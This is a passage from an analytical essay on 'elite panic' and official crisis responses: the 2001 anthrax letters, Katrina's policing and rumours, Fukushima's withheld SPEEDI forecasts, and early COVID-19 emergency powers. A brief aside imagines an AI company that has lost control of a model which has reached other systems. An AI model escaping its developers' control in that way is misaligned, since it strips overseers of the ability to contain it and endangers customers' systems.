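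Cipro is the most likely exception, because a frightened person far from any letter could buy a course and leave less for somebody who needed it. Finding out whether people hoarded the drug would require comparing private purchases with the supply, but the official reviews concentrate on people whom health officials told to take antibiotics. Those people often took too little. *Anthrax Postexposure Prophylaxis in Postal Workers, Connecticut, 2001* (Williams, Noviello and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 100 randomly chosen workers, of whom 94 obtained antibiotics, 68 started them and 21 of those stopped. Some doubted they had been exposed, and others had side effects. At Brentwood, 78% of employees collected the main 50-day supply.

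People demanded Cipro partly because they wanted equal treatment. Capitol Hill staff had received it, and the press called it the drug of choice. CDC then switched its advice to doxycycline, which worked equally well against this strain, cost less and avoided breeding resistance to Cipro. Postal workers wrongly concluded that they were getting an inferior drug, though their suspicion is easy to understand. On Capitol Hill, well over a thousand people had received a first course that investigators later decided they did not need to continue. If that counts as a sensible precaution, so should a worried family's purchase, unless it left somebody else without the drug.

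### Fear, error or access

The evidence that elites acted out of fear for themselves is fairly weak. The House of Representatives closed for a five-day sweep, and the Capitol's doctors gave out swabs and pills freely. But Daschle said the Senate would stay open, and staff elsewhere in the Hart building worked until the end of the day on 15 October. The people in his office had also been in a room with visible powder and a letter saying it was anthrax. The median age of those who tested positive was 27, so most of them had little power themselves. The evidence that elites feared the public is no stronger. Postal managers mentioned the psychological importance of keeping the mail moving after September 11, but that suggests concern about morale rather than an expectation of riots. GAO also found that participants had often kept no record of their decisions, so some motives are lost.

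Scientific error explains much more, including the advice to keep Brentwood open, the refusal to give workers drugs, which was not due to a shortage, and senior officials walking around a contaminated building in ordinary clothes. CDC was also slow to favour closing Trenton, which shut on 18 October because state officials wanted to test it. Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues (2002) report in *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* that six people linked to that centre fell ill and none died.

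The error cannot explain the third row of the table. About a hundred people worked in the two Capitol mail facilities that had handled Daschle's letter before anyone opened it. If sealed letters were safe, these workers needed antibiotics no more than Brentwood's sorters did. Yet they were included in the swabbing that ended on 18 October, and according to Hsu and colleagues, the Capitol's doctors gave a first course of antibiotics to those they swabbed. GAO attributes the contrast between the Capitol and Brentwood partly to visible powder and partly to different decision-makers, but only the second explanation applies to the mail handlers.

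Unequal access to decision-makers best explains this case. Congress had its own medical office, which could hand out drugs before the evidence came in. The Postal Service had to ask an outside agency, which wanted a confirmed illness before it would act. CDC's mistake therefore left postal workers unprotected, but not congressional staff. This could happen without anyone thinking postal workers mattered less, though some workers believed that officials did. All four Brentwood patients were African American, which must have strengthened that suspicion but does not show that race influenced the decisions. Early access to a powerful AI model could follow the same pattern, with well-connected organisations getting its defensive benefits first.

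Access to antibiotics did not always follow rank. Boca Raton's postal workers got them before anyone in the Senate because their county health director was cautious. In Trenton, state officials told postal workers late on the afternoon of Friday 19 October to see their own doctors about medication. A local mayor disagreed and arranged for a hospital in the area to start treating them immediately. Nobody had settled who would pay, and the Postal Service paid $618,000 the following June.

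## New Orleans in 2005: from rescue to policing

Officials gave little sign of fearing the public during the anthrax attacks, but in New Orleans four years later, officials expressed that fear on national television. Hurricane Katrina struck on Monday 29 August 2005, the city's levees broke, and most of the city flooded. On Wednesday evening, while many people were still waiting on roofs and in attics, the mayor took the police off rescue work and sent them after looters.

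After investigating the response, a House select committee (*A Failure of Initiative*, 2006) and the Senate's homeland security committee (*Hurricane Katrina*, 2006) both concluded that city leaders had repeated sensational rumours as fact. But they also found real looting and a police force that could barely function, so officials had some grounds for fearing disorder.

### The order of 31 August

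At first the police put saving lives ahead of protecting property. KSL's *Thousands feared drowned in New Orleans* (2005) describes officers mostly standing by while people looted. Governor Kathleen Blanco had also put search and rescue ahead of everything else. But on Wednesday 31 August, Mayor Ray Nagin ordered 1,500 officers, whom Kevin McGill of the Associated Press described as virtually the entire force, to leave search and rescue. Nagin said looters were "starting to get closer to heavily populated areas", and mentioned hotels and hospitals.

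The mayor also declared "martial law". According to JURIST's *New Orleans mayor declares "martial law", pulls police from rescues to halt* (2005), he told officers to do "whatever it takes" and said they could disregard looters' civil rights. Louisiana law does not provide for martial law, so the announcement gave the police no new powers, but officers on the street may not have known that.

Rumour does not fully explain this order. Officials told the worst stories about the city's shelters in the days after it, and there had been real looting. Warren Riley, the police department's chief of operations, described "three hours of mayhem" on Canal Street, downtown, where people raided clothing and shoe shops. But state police told the House committee that the major looting had mostly stayed around Canal Street and had ended by Tuesday, the day before the order. McGill describes a crowd breaking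 into a pharmacy with a forklift truck on the Wednesday, but they came out carrying ice, water and food. Nagin may have been reacting to disorder that had already peaked, or to people who were hungry and thirsty.

The order also made little practical sense because the jail had flooded. According to *Public Safety and Security*, a chapter of the Senate report, the police had to release everyone they caught except violent offenders. In their own later review, the police concluded that "arresting subjects was not an option". Officers therefore left rescue work, where they could save lives, to do little more than chase people away.

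### What officials claimed and what investigators found

On Thursday 1 September the police superintendent, Eddie Compass, said that attackers were raping and beating people in the city, according to A&E's *Does Crime Really Increase After a Natural Disaster?* (2026). The next day Nagin blamed the havoc on crazed drug addicts. On 6 September he said on Oprah Winfrey's television show that hundreds of armed gang members had been killing and raping people in the Superdome, a stadium where more than 25,000 residents had taken shelter. Compass told her that rapists had attacked babies there.

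In a 2005 essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), Russell Dynes and Havidán Rodríguez compared such claims with the known facts. The table combines their figures with those of the two committees.

| Claim at the time | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| 200 bodies in the Superdome | Six: four natural deaths, one overdose and one apparent suicide |
| Murders and rapes in the Superdome | No murders or confirmed rapes; two arrests for attempted sexual assault |
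| Hundreds of armed gang members in the Superdome | 50 weapons among the 25,000 to 30,000 people searched at the entrance |
| 30 to 40 bodies in a freezer at the convention centre | Four bodies, one apparently a murder victim |
| Gunmen shooting at rescue helicopters | No bullet holes in any helicopter |
| 10,000 dead in the city | 972 dead in all of Louisiana by mid-October |

These findings probably miss some crime. Victims often do not report rape even in normal times, and reporting any crime was difficult that week. A police captain, Jeff Winn, saw muzzle flashes at the convention centre and thought crimes there had gone unrecorded because witnesses had scattered. The National Guard found only 13 weapons among 19,000 people at the centre, but it searched them as they boarded buses, and by then anyone with a gun had had days to hide it or leave. However, searchers did not find the bodies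 that mass killing would have left.

Nagin and Compass broadcast alarming information, which officials in an elite panic usually withhold, partly because they had little reliable information themselves. The emergency call centre was down and the police radio system had crashed. Officers shared one channel with every other emergency service in the area, and sometimes waited 20 minutes to speak. City leaders heard rumours and repeated them to reporters, which gave the rumours official backing. A cyberattack that disabled phones and dispatch systems could leave officials just as dependent on rumour.

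Some officials saw the danger of rumours at the time. William Lokey, who led the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) operation in Louisiana, said on 1 September that press reports contradicted what he was hearing from the scene. Jeff Smith, a state emergency official, warned the same day that controlling rumours would be "key". The city had a plan that barred spokesmen from repeating unconfirmed rumours, but Compass and Nagin ignored it.

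Local officials may also have had a motive other than fear. Dynes and Rodríguez suggest that they publicised the estimate of 10,000 deaths to speed up outside help. This is plausible for the first few days, but less so for the claims of 6 September, because federal help had begun to arrive in force three days earlier.

### From civil unrest to war zone

Tierney and colleagues studied coverage of victims and of the official response in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* from 29 August to 11 September 2005. They looked for frames, recurring ways of presenting an event that suggest to readers what kind of event it is. Early stories used a "civil unrest" frame and described residents in language normally used for riots. Later stories used a "war zone" frame and compared the city with Iraq.

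The study was qualitative, and its authors call the results preliminary. They quote stories they consider typical but do not count them, so the study cannot show what share of the coverage used either frame. They also say that nobody yet had solid data on how much looting had occurred. A later analysis, *Disaster mythology*, found that press reports of looting in New Orleans mostly repeated second-hand accounts.

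Officials spoke much as the newspapers did. Blanco warned lawbreakers that hundreds of National Guard troops hardened in Iraq had landed in the city. "They have M-16s, and they're locked and loaded," she said. A National Guard commander said New Orleans would look like "little Somalia". A thousand military police then "stormed" the convention centre, as one press report put it, and searched hundreds of evacuees for guns and drugs. Guard officials told the House committee that they had met no resistance.

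The authorities also restricted the press. Soldiers told reporters to stay 300 metres away from teams recovering bodies, and on 10 September commanders announced that the media would have "zero access" to that work. CNN had to get a court order to lift the ban.

Tierney and colleagues argue that the frames helped to guide and justify the military response, which reached more than 72,000 personnel by 13 September. They are probably right that war talk affected how soldiers treated residents. It is harder to show that the frames caused the deployment, since a flooded city with a broken police force needed outside help anyway. President Bush tried to take control of the response, and Blanco refused. But the Senate committee complained that the federal government sent police too slowly, and if federal officials had been panicking about looters, they would presumably have hurried. The Louisiana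 State Police asked the FBI for tactical teams on 30 August, but two days later only 45 Justice Department agents were reportedly in the city.

Race also affected the coverage. In one widely circulated set of photographs, captions described Black residents as "looting" goods and white residents as "finding" them. Berger (2020), in *Constructing crime framing disaster*, argues that reporters without credible sources relied on rumour and helped to create a racialised "looter class". In his view, this helped the state regain control through imprisonment, already its policy, rather than through welfare or mutual aid. On this account, the response to Katrina owed more to the way government had long treated poor Black residents than to sudden fear. Both explanations can be true, since Tierney includes fear of the poor and of minorities among the features of elite panic.

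### The evidence of real disorder

Crime records partly support the officials. Frailing and Harper (2010), in *School Kids and Oil Rigs*, used burglary as a stand-in for looting and compared three storms that hit New Orleans, in 1947, 1965 and 2005. Burglary rates were significantly higher around Katrina than around the other two storms, in both the month before and the month after. The security company Pinkerton, in *Hurricanes and Crime*, cites their work for an increase of almost 200% from the month before Katrina to the month after. Burglaries in the city had fallen after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. *Examining Postdisaster Behavior Through a Criminological Lens* also reports short-term increases in burglary after several recent disasters.

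Frailing and Harper blame severe inequality, which had grown as the city lost people and well-paid manufacturing jobs. Quarantelli explained the looting on St Croix in a similar way. Frailing and Harper's figures are limited because most residents had left, so any burglary rate per resident depends on how many people the researchers assume had stayed. Burglary figures also do not separate people who broke into shops to take televisions from those who took water. Some police officers also took supplies from abandoned shops.

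The best-known evidence against widespread looting is weaker than it looks. Barsky, Trainor and Torres (2006), in *Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, interviewed 64 people and learned that a temporary jail in the main railway station had recorded 237 arrests by 28 September. They compared this with an average of 48.7 thefts and burglaries a day in 2004 and inferred that arrests for these crimes had decreased. But the 2004 figure counts crimes rather than arrests, and police had nowhere to hold looters for part of the period.

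Their interviews also show how little anyone knew about what people took. An officer at the jail guessed that 75% of looting cases involved necessities, while an evacuee thought 80% of looters took luxuries. Some people who admitted taking goods said they had shared them.

The murder figures have a similar problem. The district attorney counted four murders in the week after the storm and called that typical for a city that expected 200 a year. But most residents had left, so four murders meant a much higher rate per person than usual.

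There was also real gunfire. State wildlife officers rescuing people by boat reported shots on the Monday evening, and officials said that one or more looters had critically wounded a police officer. The *Los Angeles Times* article *New Orleans Death Toll May Soar; Survivors Desperate; Looters Brazen* describes a man with a machete taking a resident's truck. State and local officials later said that trapped residents had fired many of the shots to attract rescuers, but a commander without a working radio could not tell those shots from an attack.

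Of the city's 1,668 police officers, at least 147 did not report for duty and floodwater cut off about 300 more, according to *After Katrina Washed Away* (2007), a review of the city's justice system. About 90% of the force stayed on duty, many without uniforms, cars or ammunition.

In neighbouring Plaquemines Parish, the sheriff moved his vehicles to high ground and evacuated his prisoners before the storm. His officers went straight to rescue work afterwards, and he reported no major crime problems. They also broke into shops to feed people in a shelter, and he later asked the owners to forgive him. In Pearl River County, Mississippi, looting and other security problems largely ended once officials could hand out food, ice and water. Neither place had to manage such a large city, but both examples suggest that working police cars and water supplies would have done more for order in New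 Orleans than a crackdown.

### How much rescue was lost

Tierney and colleagues say the decision to stop police rescues directly affected stranded people's chances of survival, but nobody has calculated how many died as a result. The number of officers involved is a poor guide to the death toll because the flood had cut off about 300 of them, so far fewer than 1,500 can have been pulling people out of houses. The police department also owned only five boats, according to *Search and Rescue*, another chapter of the Senate report. Officers had to commandeer and hot-wire others.

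Other agencies carried out most of the rescues. Of the more than 60,000 people rescued after the storm, the Coast Guard saved over 33,000, and Louisiana's wildlife department and crews from other states saved about 21,000. Nobody counted how many people the city's police and firefighters saved. Nagin's order may well have led to deaths, but it probably removed a small part of the rescue effort.

The loss was clearer the next day, Thursday 1 September, when FEMA ordered its search teams in New Orleans to stop work for the whole day. All teams had stopped until the National Guard could help with security, according to an internal e-mail quoted by the Associated Press. A fire captain then pulled back his crews on FEMA's advice, although some firefighters ignored him. No other rescue official who spoke to the Senate committee said that conditions that day would have made them stop, though the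 committee accepted that the need for security may have been real.

FEMA's teams rescued a little over 6,000 people in all. If they did most of that work in about a week, the lost day delayed somewhat fewer than a thousand rescues, and other crews would have reached some of those people anyway. Armed escorts might have prevented the delay. The Interior Department had offered FEMA two teams of law enforcement officers the day before the storm, but FEMA did not use them.

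Fear also kept help out of the city. Blanco's chief of staff said that 1,000 FEMA employees due to arrive that Wednesday had turned back because of security concerns. Truck drivers carrying water, food and medicine refused to enter without military escorts, which took soldiers away from relief work. A FEMA medical team left the Superdome because it felt unsafe there. One evacuee told Barsky and colleagues that reports of looting had also kept him in his flooded home until police forced him to leave. Together, these delays may have done more harm than the mayor's order.

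Even so, poor preparation probably delayed rescues more than fear did. The fire department had no boats. Before the storm, FEMA had placed only three search teams in Louisiana, about 340 miles from New Orleans. State and federal rescuers did not set up a joint command until Wednesday. Better information about crime would not have fixed the shortage of boats and buses.

### Orders to shoot and a closed bridge

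Some officers came to believe they could shoot looters. According to Police Magazine's *Katrina* (2010), current and former officers said such an order had circulated in the department. Some said they had refused to carry it out, while others had taken it as a real change in the rules on deadly force. Nobody has established who first gave the order, or whether the officers who shot 11 civilians in the days after the storm had heard it.

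In San Francisco in 1906, the order to kill looters clearly came from Mayor Schmitz, who printed and posted it on the day of the earthquake. Official counts of the people shot were in single figures, but some later estimates run into the hundreds. Many residents believed the city was under martial law, although nobody had lawfully declared it. Troops also forced residents out of homes they might have saved from the fires, so, as in New Orleans, controlling the public interfered with fighting the disaster.

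The worst known police shooting after Katrina began on 4 September, when New Orleans officers answered a mistaken radio call about police under fire near the Danziger Bridge. They arrived in a rented truck and shot at unarmed residents, killing James Brissette, who was 17, and Ronald Madison, a 40-year-old man with a mental disability, and wounding four others. Fear and the stories of gunmen may help explain why they opened fire, but not the cover-up, in which officers invented a gunfight and planted a gun to support their story. Five of them pleaded guilty in 2016, after a judge threw out their earlier convictions because of misconduct by prosecutors.

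Fear of looters also led police to close a way out of the city. On 1 September, police from the suburb of Gretna and two other forces blocked the bridge over the Mississippi to people leaving New Orleans on foot, most of them Black. At least one officer fired a shotgun over their heads. Gretna's police chief, Arthur Lawson, said that if he had let them cross, his town would have been looted and burned. He had some reason to worry, because looters had set fire to a nearby shopping centre the day before. Officials also said the town, which had already bused several thousand evacuees to safety, had no food or shelter left to offer, though many of the people on the bridge only wanted to walk through it.

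## Fukushima in 2011: radiation forecasts kept from the public

In 2011, Japanese government agencies had roughly accurate radiation forecasts but did not give them to the people at risk, whereas city leaders in New Orleans had spread false rumours after losing their sources of information. On 11 March an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down within four days, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The accident is the closest older parallel to an AI failure because residents could not see the radiation, and only specialists could measure it or predict where it would go.

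### What the forecasts showed

Japan's System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information, or SPEEDI, was meant to combine weather data with readings from the reactors to predict the radiation doses people would receive in a nuclear accident. After the earthquake, the readings stopped. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of the government inquiry's final report, traces part of the failure to a relay device with no backup battery. TEPCO had tried to connect one in November 2010, but the cable was too short and nobody finished the job. Even if connected, the battery might have lasted only two hours, and the government's own data line also failed on the afternoon of the earthquake.

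SPEEDI's operators therefore assumed that the plant was releasing one becquerel an hour, a tiny invented amount. Nobody could estimate doses from the results, but they showed which way the radioactive material would drift. From 16:00 on 11 March, the science ministry, the nuclear regulator and other agencies received a new forecast every hour. The table compares the forecasts with the government's orders to residents.

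| Order | Time | Forecast direction of the plume |
|---|---|---|
| Leave within 3 km | 11 March, 21:23 | Out to sea all night |
| Leave within 10 km | 12 March, 05:44 | Out to sea until noon, then south, west and north in turn |
| Leave within 20 km | 12 March, 18:25 | North at first, then mostly out to sea until morning |
| Stay indoors at 20 to 30 km | 15 March, 11:00 | South-west at first, then west to north-west from 13:00 until 02:00 |

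Agencies could also ask for special forecasts. On 12 March the regulator received one before TEPCO released gas from a reactor, and another 73 minutes after that reactor's building exploded. At 06:51 on 15 March it received a map showing that the ground north-west of the plant would be contaminated. Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* later compared the forecasts with radiation measurements. The hourly forecasts followed the plume's movements with an error of two or three hours, but did badly when there was almost no wind.

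According to the government inquiry, none of the agencies used the hourly SPEEDI forecasts to plan evacuations or considered publishing them, because the forecasts did not show actual doses. But people choosing a road out of town need to know which way the radiation is likely to spread, even if nobody can tell them the dose. The science ministry did use SPEEDI to decide where to send a monitoring team on 15 March, but it did not warn residents. That evening one of the ministry's cars measured 330 microsieverts an hour in the town of Namie, enough to give someone outdoors about a millisievert in three hours.

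An AI company could face a similar choice after losing control of a model. It might know which systems the model could reach long before it knew what the model had done there. Customers could use that incomplete information to disconnect their own systems.

### Namie and the north-west

On 12 March, with no guidance from Tokyo, Namie's officials led thousands of residents to the Tsushima district because they expected the wind to carry any radiation south. The evacuees stayed for three nights. Onishi and Fackler (2011), in *Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril*, describe children playing outside and parents cooking rice in water from a mountain stream. They write that the wind had been blowing directly towards Tsushima, as SPEEDI's forecasts had shown, and that town officials learned of them only two months later.

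The forecasts only partly support this account. They showed the plume moving north-west on the afternoon of 12 March, but it then blew mostly out to sea until the evening of the 14th. The large release that contaminated the north-west came on 15 March. Namie's mayor had decided that morning to move people to Nihonmatsu, so those who left promptly may have missed the worst of it. The government inquiry thinks that people who set out at around 15:00 probably travelled the same way as the plume. It says the same of Minamisoma residents, many of whom went to Iitate and Kawamata after their city offered help to anyone who wanted to leave.

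Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed its own commission, which surveyed evacuees. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) found that about half of Namie's residents had temporarily gone to places with high radiation.

Missing data cannot excuse the government's later delay in evacuating contaminated areas. American aircraft mapped the contamination between 17 and 20 March, and the science ministry confirmed on the 20th that the map matched ground measurements. On 23 March the Nuclear Safety Commission, an official advisory body, used SPEEDI to work backwards from measurements and estimated high doses outside the evacuation zone. The government published the estimate that day. It did not extend the zone, because the estimate assumed that people spent 24 hours a day outdoors, and it chose to check children's thyroids first.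 The government took another month to evacuate the contaminated areas.

### Fear of panic or confusion over responsibility

Reporters asked the science ministry for SPEEDI's forecasts on 15 March. The ministry's leaders looked at a calculation of what would happen if all the radioactive material escaped at once, which showed a highly radioactive cloud crossing north-eastern Japan. They did not decide whether to release the calculation.

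The next morning Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, assigned the Nuclear Safety Commission to evaluate radiation measurements. Nobody at the meeting mentioned SPEEDI, but the science ministry decided that the system was now the commission's responsibility and sent over its two operators. The commission accepted the operators but did not think it had taken over the system. For several crucial days, each body could believe that publishing the forecasts was someone else's job. World Nuclear News' *Fault lines in Japanese nuclear regime* reports that the government inquiry thought the regulator or the national emergency headquarters should have passed the forecasts on.

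Bellona (2011) quotes another explanation, from Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister. He said the data were incomplete and inaccurate, that he first saw them on 23 March, and that "on that day, we made them public". The estimate that the commission had worked out from measurements did come out that day, but the hourly forecasts remained unpublished until Edano ordered everything released on 25 April. The agencies finished putting the forecasts online by 3 May.

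There is some evidence that officials feared the public's reaction. By mid-April they had nearly agreed to withhold the calculations based on hypothetical releases because they thought the public would find them confusing, but Edano overruled them. The government inquiry initially reported that someone at the ministry's meeting on 15 March had warned of "unnecessary confusion", but other participants denied it and the inquiry withdrew the passage. Confusion is also a milder worry than panic, since people could mistake a hypothetical release for a real one without panicking.

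Press accounts went further. The Los Angeles Times article *Japan, utility at fault for response to nuclear disaster, report says*, which covered one of the investigations, said ministries had held back critical information "fearing a national panic". Onishi and Fackler emphasized fear of blame more. In a passage that the blog Desdemona Despair reposted, they describe bureaucrats avoiding responsibility and criticism, and politicians who apparently feared having to enlarge the evacuation zone.

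The Diet commission describes officials who worried about public opinion before the accident, although its conclusions and findings do not use the term "elite panic". From 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission was reviewing its emergency guidelines, but it feared that new precautions would alarm residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe, and that their worries would strengthen opposition to a plutonium fuel project. During the accident, the regulator stopped TEPCO from announcing a rise in pressure at one reactor. Edano repeatedly said that the radiation had no immediate effects on health, without giving evidence or explaining why people still had to leave.

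The Diet commission largely defends the government on the forecasts. It considers SPEEDI too unreliable for setting evacuation zones without data on the release, and says the public "mistakenly believed" that officials had held back the estimate published in March. That estimate did not exist in the first days, but the public was right to suspect that officials had other forecasts they were not publishing.

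The independent commission provides a clearer link to elite panic. The think tank Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation set it up under Koichi Kitazawa, a former head of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (Funabashi 2026, *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*). The commission's February 2012 report drew on interviews with more than 300 people (Scientific American, *Chaos among Officials Bedeviled Japan During 2011 Tsunami Disaster*).

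In a magazine column that November, *情報はだれのものか* ("Whose Information Is It?"), the chairman wrote that elite panic arose many times during the accident (Kitazawa, 2012). His examples include the failure to release SPEEDI's forecasts and the removal of a regulator's spokesman who had just told reporters that a meltdown might be under way. But he presents several of these examples as questions about why people were not told, and the column does not show what the officials were thinking. He also blames officials' habit of waiting until information was reliable, by which time people might no longer need it.

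More broadly, the commission blamed poor preparation, which Funabashi and Kay Kitazawa attribute partly to the myth that nuclear power was absolutely safe. In slides for Japan's energy agency, Michael Shellenberger, an American campaigner for nuclear power, cites Funabashi and gives Prime Minister Naoto Kan's interference in the chain of command as an example of elite panic. Used this way, the term does not refer to officials expecting riots. Kan did fly to the damaged plant and disrupt work there, but the Diet commission attributes his intervention largely to a lack of information and distrust of TEPCO.

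### The study that considered Tokyo

While engineers were still trying to cool the reactors, Kan asked Shunsuke Kondo, the chairman of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, which areas would need evacuating if, in the words of the Austrian ministry BMK, "everything that could go wrong did go wrong". Kondo answered on 25 March that his main fear was a pool of used fuel at the plant running dry and burning. The government might then have to make everyone within 170 km leave, and help people move away voluntarily from places as far as 250 km away, including central Tokyo. According to the ministry, 50 million people lived in these areas.

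A few senior officials saw the study, and the government then kept it secret. According to The Japan Times' *Cabinet kept alarming nuke report secret* (2012), officials treated it as Kondo's personal document until the end of December so they could deny it existed. The Mainichi published an outline that month, and The Japan Times' *Tokyo exodus nuke reports worst scenario* (2012) reports obtaining a copy under the disclosure law. The Associated Press' *Japan kept silent on worst nuclear crisis scenario* (2012) says officials kept the study secret because they feared widespread panic.

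Kondo defended the secrecy. He said in the Daily Herald's *Japan official faults nuke design, defends secrecy* that the authorities would have had as much as a week or two to widen the evacuation if the worst had begun. He told The Japan Times, in *Crisis never came close to scenario meriting Tokyo evacuation panel chief* (2012), that the scenario was "total fiction" and was written to work out how to prevent an escalation.

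This defence is reasonable for late March. At Three Mile Island, many more people had left than officials advised, and even a calm departure of a small share of Tokyo's residents could have blocked roads that others needed. But the secrecy lasted nine months, and embarrassment explains the later months better than fear of panic does. While the danger lasted, the secrecy also kept hospitals and local governments outside the small group from preparing for an evacuation they did not know was possible. The officials' motives are hard to establish because a task force that Kan chaired kept no records of its meetings (Quintana, 2012).

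### Would earlier warnings have saved lives?

The strongest argument for caution is that the evacuation itself killed many people. The Diet commission counted 60 patients who died in March from complications of the evacuation. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* reports that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after leaving, and 17 more died within three months. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* explains that staff hurried patients onto buses and interrupted their medical care. The patients who died had not received excessive radiation, and the causes of death included kidney failure and hypothermia.

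According to the same paper, nearly 1,500 evacuees over 65 died within about a year because of the stress of changed living conditions and poorer medical care. This larger total is less certain because local committees certify "disaster-related deaths" when families apply, using a legal definition but no uniform standard. Some of the people they count would also have died that year anyway.

*Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* compares the two risks for 191 residents and 184 staff of three nursing homes. It estimates that the residents lost 11,000 days of life in total, or about 58 days each, because of the rapid evacuation on 22 March. If everyone had stayed and received 100 millisieverts of radiation, residents and staff together would have lost 5,800 days. At 20 millisieverts, they would have lost 1,100. The homes evacuated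 voluntarily to avoid radiation, so officials who worried that alarming news would lead people to make dangerous decisions had reason to.

Radiation doses were mostly low. Among about 14,000 residents of three badly affected towns and villages, the Diet commission estimates that 0.7% received 10 millisieverts or more from outside the body in the first four months. Thyroid checks in late March found no child above the official screening level. Publishing the forecasts earlier would therefore probably have prevented little radiation illness, though officials could not have known this when they withheld them.

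Withholding the forecasts did not make the evacuation safer. The hospital patients were part of an evacuation that the government based on distance from the plant rather than on the forecasts. People in the 20 to 30 km zone stayed indoors for weeks, short of supplies and information, before the government told them they could leave voluntarily. Kitazawa adds that foreign websites published contamination maps before Japan did, and that people concluded their government was hiding something. Evacuees also met bullying and discrimination where they moved, according to the International House of Japan (2026). This mistreatment was not the mass flight that officials are supposed to have feared.

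*Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data* quotes the government inquiry's conclusion that the forecasts would have helped towns and residents "to decide when and where to evacuate more appropriately". That seems right for 15 March, because the regulator had the map of the north-west about six hours before the wind was due to turn that way. A warning to avoid Iitate and Kawamata, or to stay indoors until the plume had passed, would have been little burden to people who were already deciding where to go. But publishing the worst-case study with no advice for hospitals and nursing homes could have made evacuation decisions worse, by prompting more of them to move frail patients in a hurry.

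## COVID-19: reassurance, emergency powers and what outlasted them

Investigators of the Fukushima accident disagreed about whether officials had feared a panic, but in the first months of COVID-19 some leaders said openly that they feared one. They played down the danger to keep people calm. Within weeks, governments across the world were taking emergency powers, which let them act faster or restrict more than the law normally allows. The pandemic is also an unusually good test of the ratchet, the claim that powers taken in an emergency tend to stay after it ends, because almost every government faced the same threat at about the same time.

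### Leaders who wanted calm

Police in Wuhan, where the outbreak began, silenced some of the earliest warnings. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, told former classmates in a private chat group that his hospital had patients with an illness like SARS. Four days later police made him sign a statement that he had spread untrue comments and disturbed social order. China's government did not confirm until 20 January that the disease passed between people. By then the city and the province had held their annual political meetings, and a public banquet for about 40,000 families had gone ahead.

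The charge of disturbing social order suggests some fear of how people would react, but Chinese police often use such language against unofficial news. The mayor, Zhou Xianwang, gave a bureaucratic explanation on state television, saying that a local government needed permission from above to release this kind of information. He also said about five million people had left before the city closed its stations and airport on 23 January. Most were probably travelling for the Lunar New Year, though some hurried out overnight after hearing of the closure. Officials who expected people to leave would have been right to worry, because people fleeing an epidemic can spread it.

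The evidence of President Trump's motive is better. On 7 February 2020 he told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than even severe flu. Later that month he told the public that the number of American cases would soon be close to zero. On 19 March he told Woodward, on tape, "I wanted to always play it down," because "I don't want to create a panic." Leaders rarely state this fear during a crisis. But Trump was explaining himself to an author writing a book about him, six days after declaring a national emergency. The falling stock market and the November election could also have been reasons to play down the virus.

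On 2 March, a day after New York City's first confirmed case, Mayor Bill de Blasio encouraged New Yorkers to go on with their lives and get out on the town. He said only later that he had wanted to avoid panic, so his case is weaker evidence of that motive than Trump's tape. Like Royal Copeland in 1918, he may simply have misread the epidemic.

American health officials had a narrower and better-founded fear about masks, which were in short supply. On 29 February the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people to stop buying them, saying that masks did not protect the general public but that hospital staff needed them. In early April the government began advising everyone to wear cloth masks, and officials had to persuade people they had just told that masks would not protect them. An honest request to leave medical masks for hospitals would have avoided that problem.

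### What people did

Many people took precautions before anyone ordered them to. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to track visits to American businesses in spring 2020. They compared nearby businesses under different local governments, where one had imposed restrictions and the other had not. Visits fell by about 60%, but legal restrictions explained only about 7 percentage points of the fall.

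People also offered help. In late March England's health service asked for 250,000 volunteers to deliver medicines and phone people who were isolating, and about 750,000 signed up within days. Neighbours across Britain set up thousands of mutual aid groups to shop for people who could not go out.

Stockpiling emptied shelves, but few people hoarded on a large scale. The market research firm Kantar found that only 3% of people buying dried pasta in Britain that March took home extraordinary quantities. Most shoppers added a few items and went to the shops more often. Families who were suddenly eating every meal at home needed more food anyway, and supermarkets keep only a few days' stock. Officials who expected shortages were therefore right, even though few people hoarded. Supermarkets dealt with the problem by limiting how much each customer could buy.

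Compliance weakened as restrictions continued, and crowds in several countries protested against them. Some of these protests may have spread the virus, but they were political opposition and had little to do with panic in the strict sense.

### Why governments declared emergencies

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over the virus. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, asked whether the disease or the appeal of extra power better explained which governments did so. They scored constitutions from 0 to 1 on the powers a declaration gives the executive, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media. They then followed 158 countries day by day until each declared an emergency or the study ended.

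Governments with more to gain were much more likely to declare an emergency. The results imply that an extra tenth of a point on the scale multiplied the odds of a declaration on any given day by about 2.3. Each doubling of known infections also roughly doubled the odds, assuming the study used natural logarithms, as economists usually do. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant", but their own figures contradict this. Their case is stronger on hospitals. Governments often said they had to protect hospitals from being overwhelmed, but countries with fewer beds were no more likely to declare an emergency.

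Bjørnskov and Voigt think governments behaved like "power-maximizers". But a government that only wanted to save lives would also declare an emergency more readily where this gave it greater powers, because a declaration that grants no useful powers achieves little. Among democracies whose leaders had little power to rule by decree, 79% declared an emergency where the constitution offered large additional powers, and the same share did where it offered small ones. This raw comparison lacks the study's statistical controls, but it does not suggest that governments simply wanted more power.

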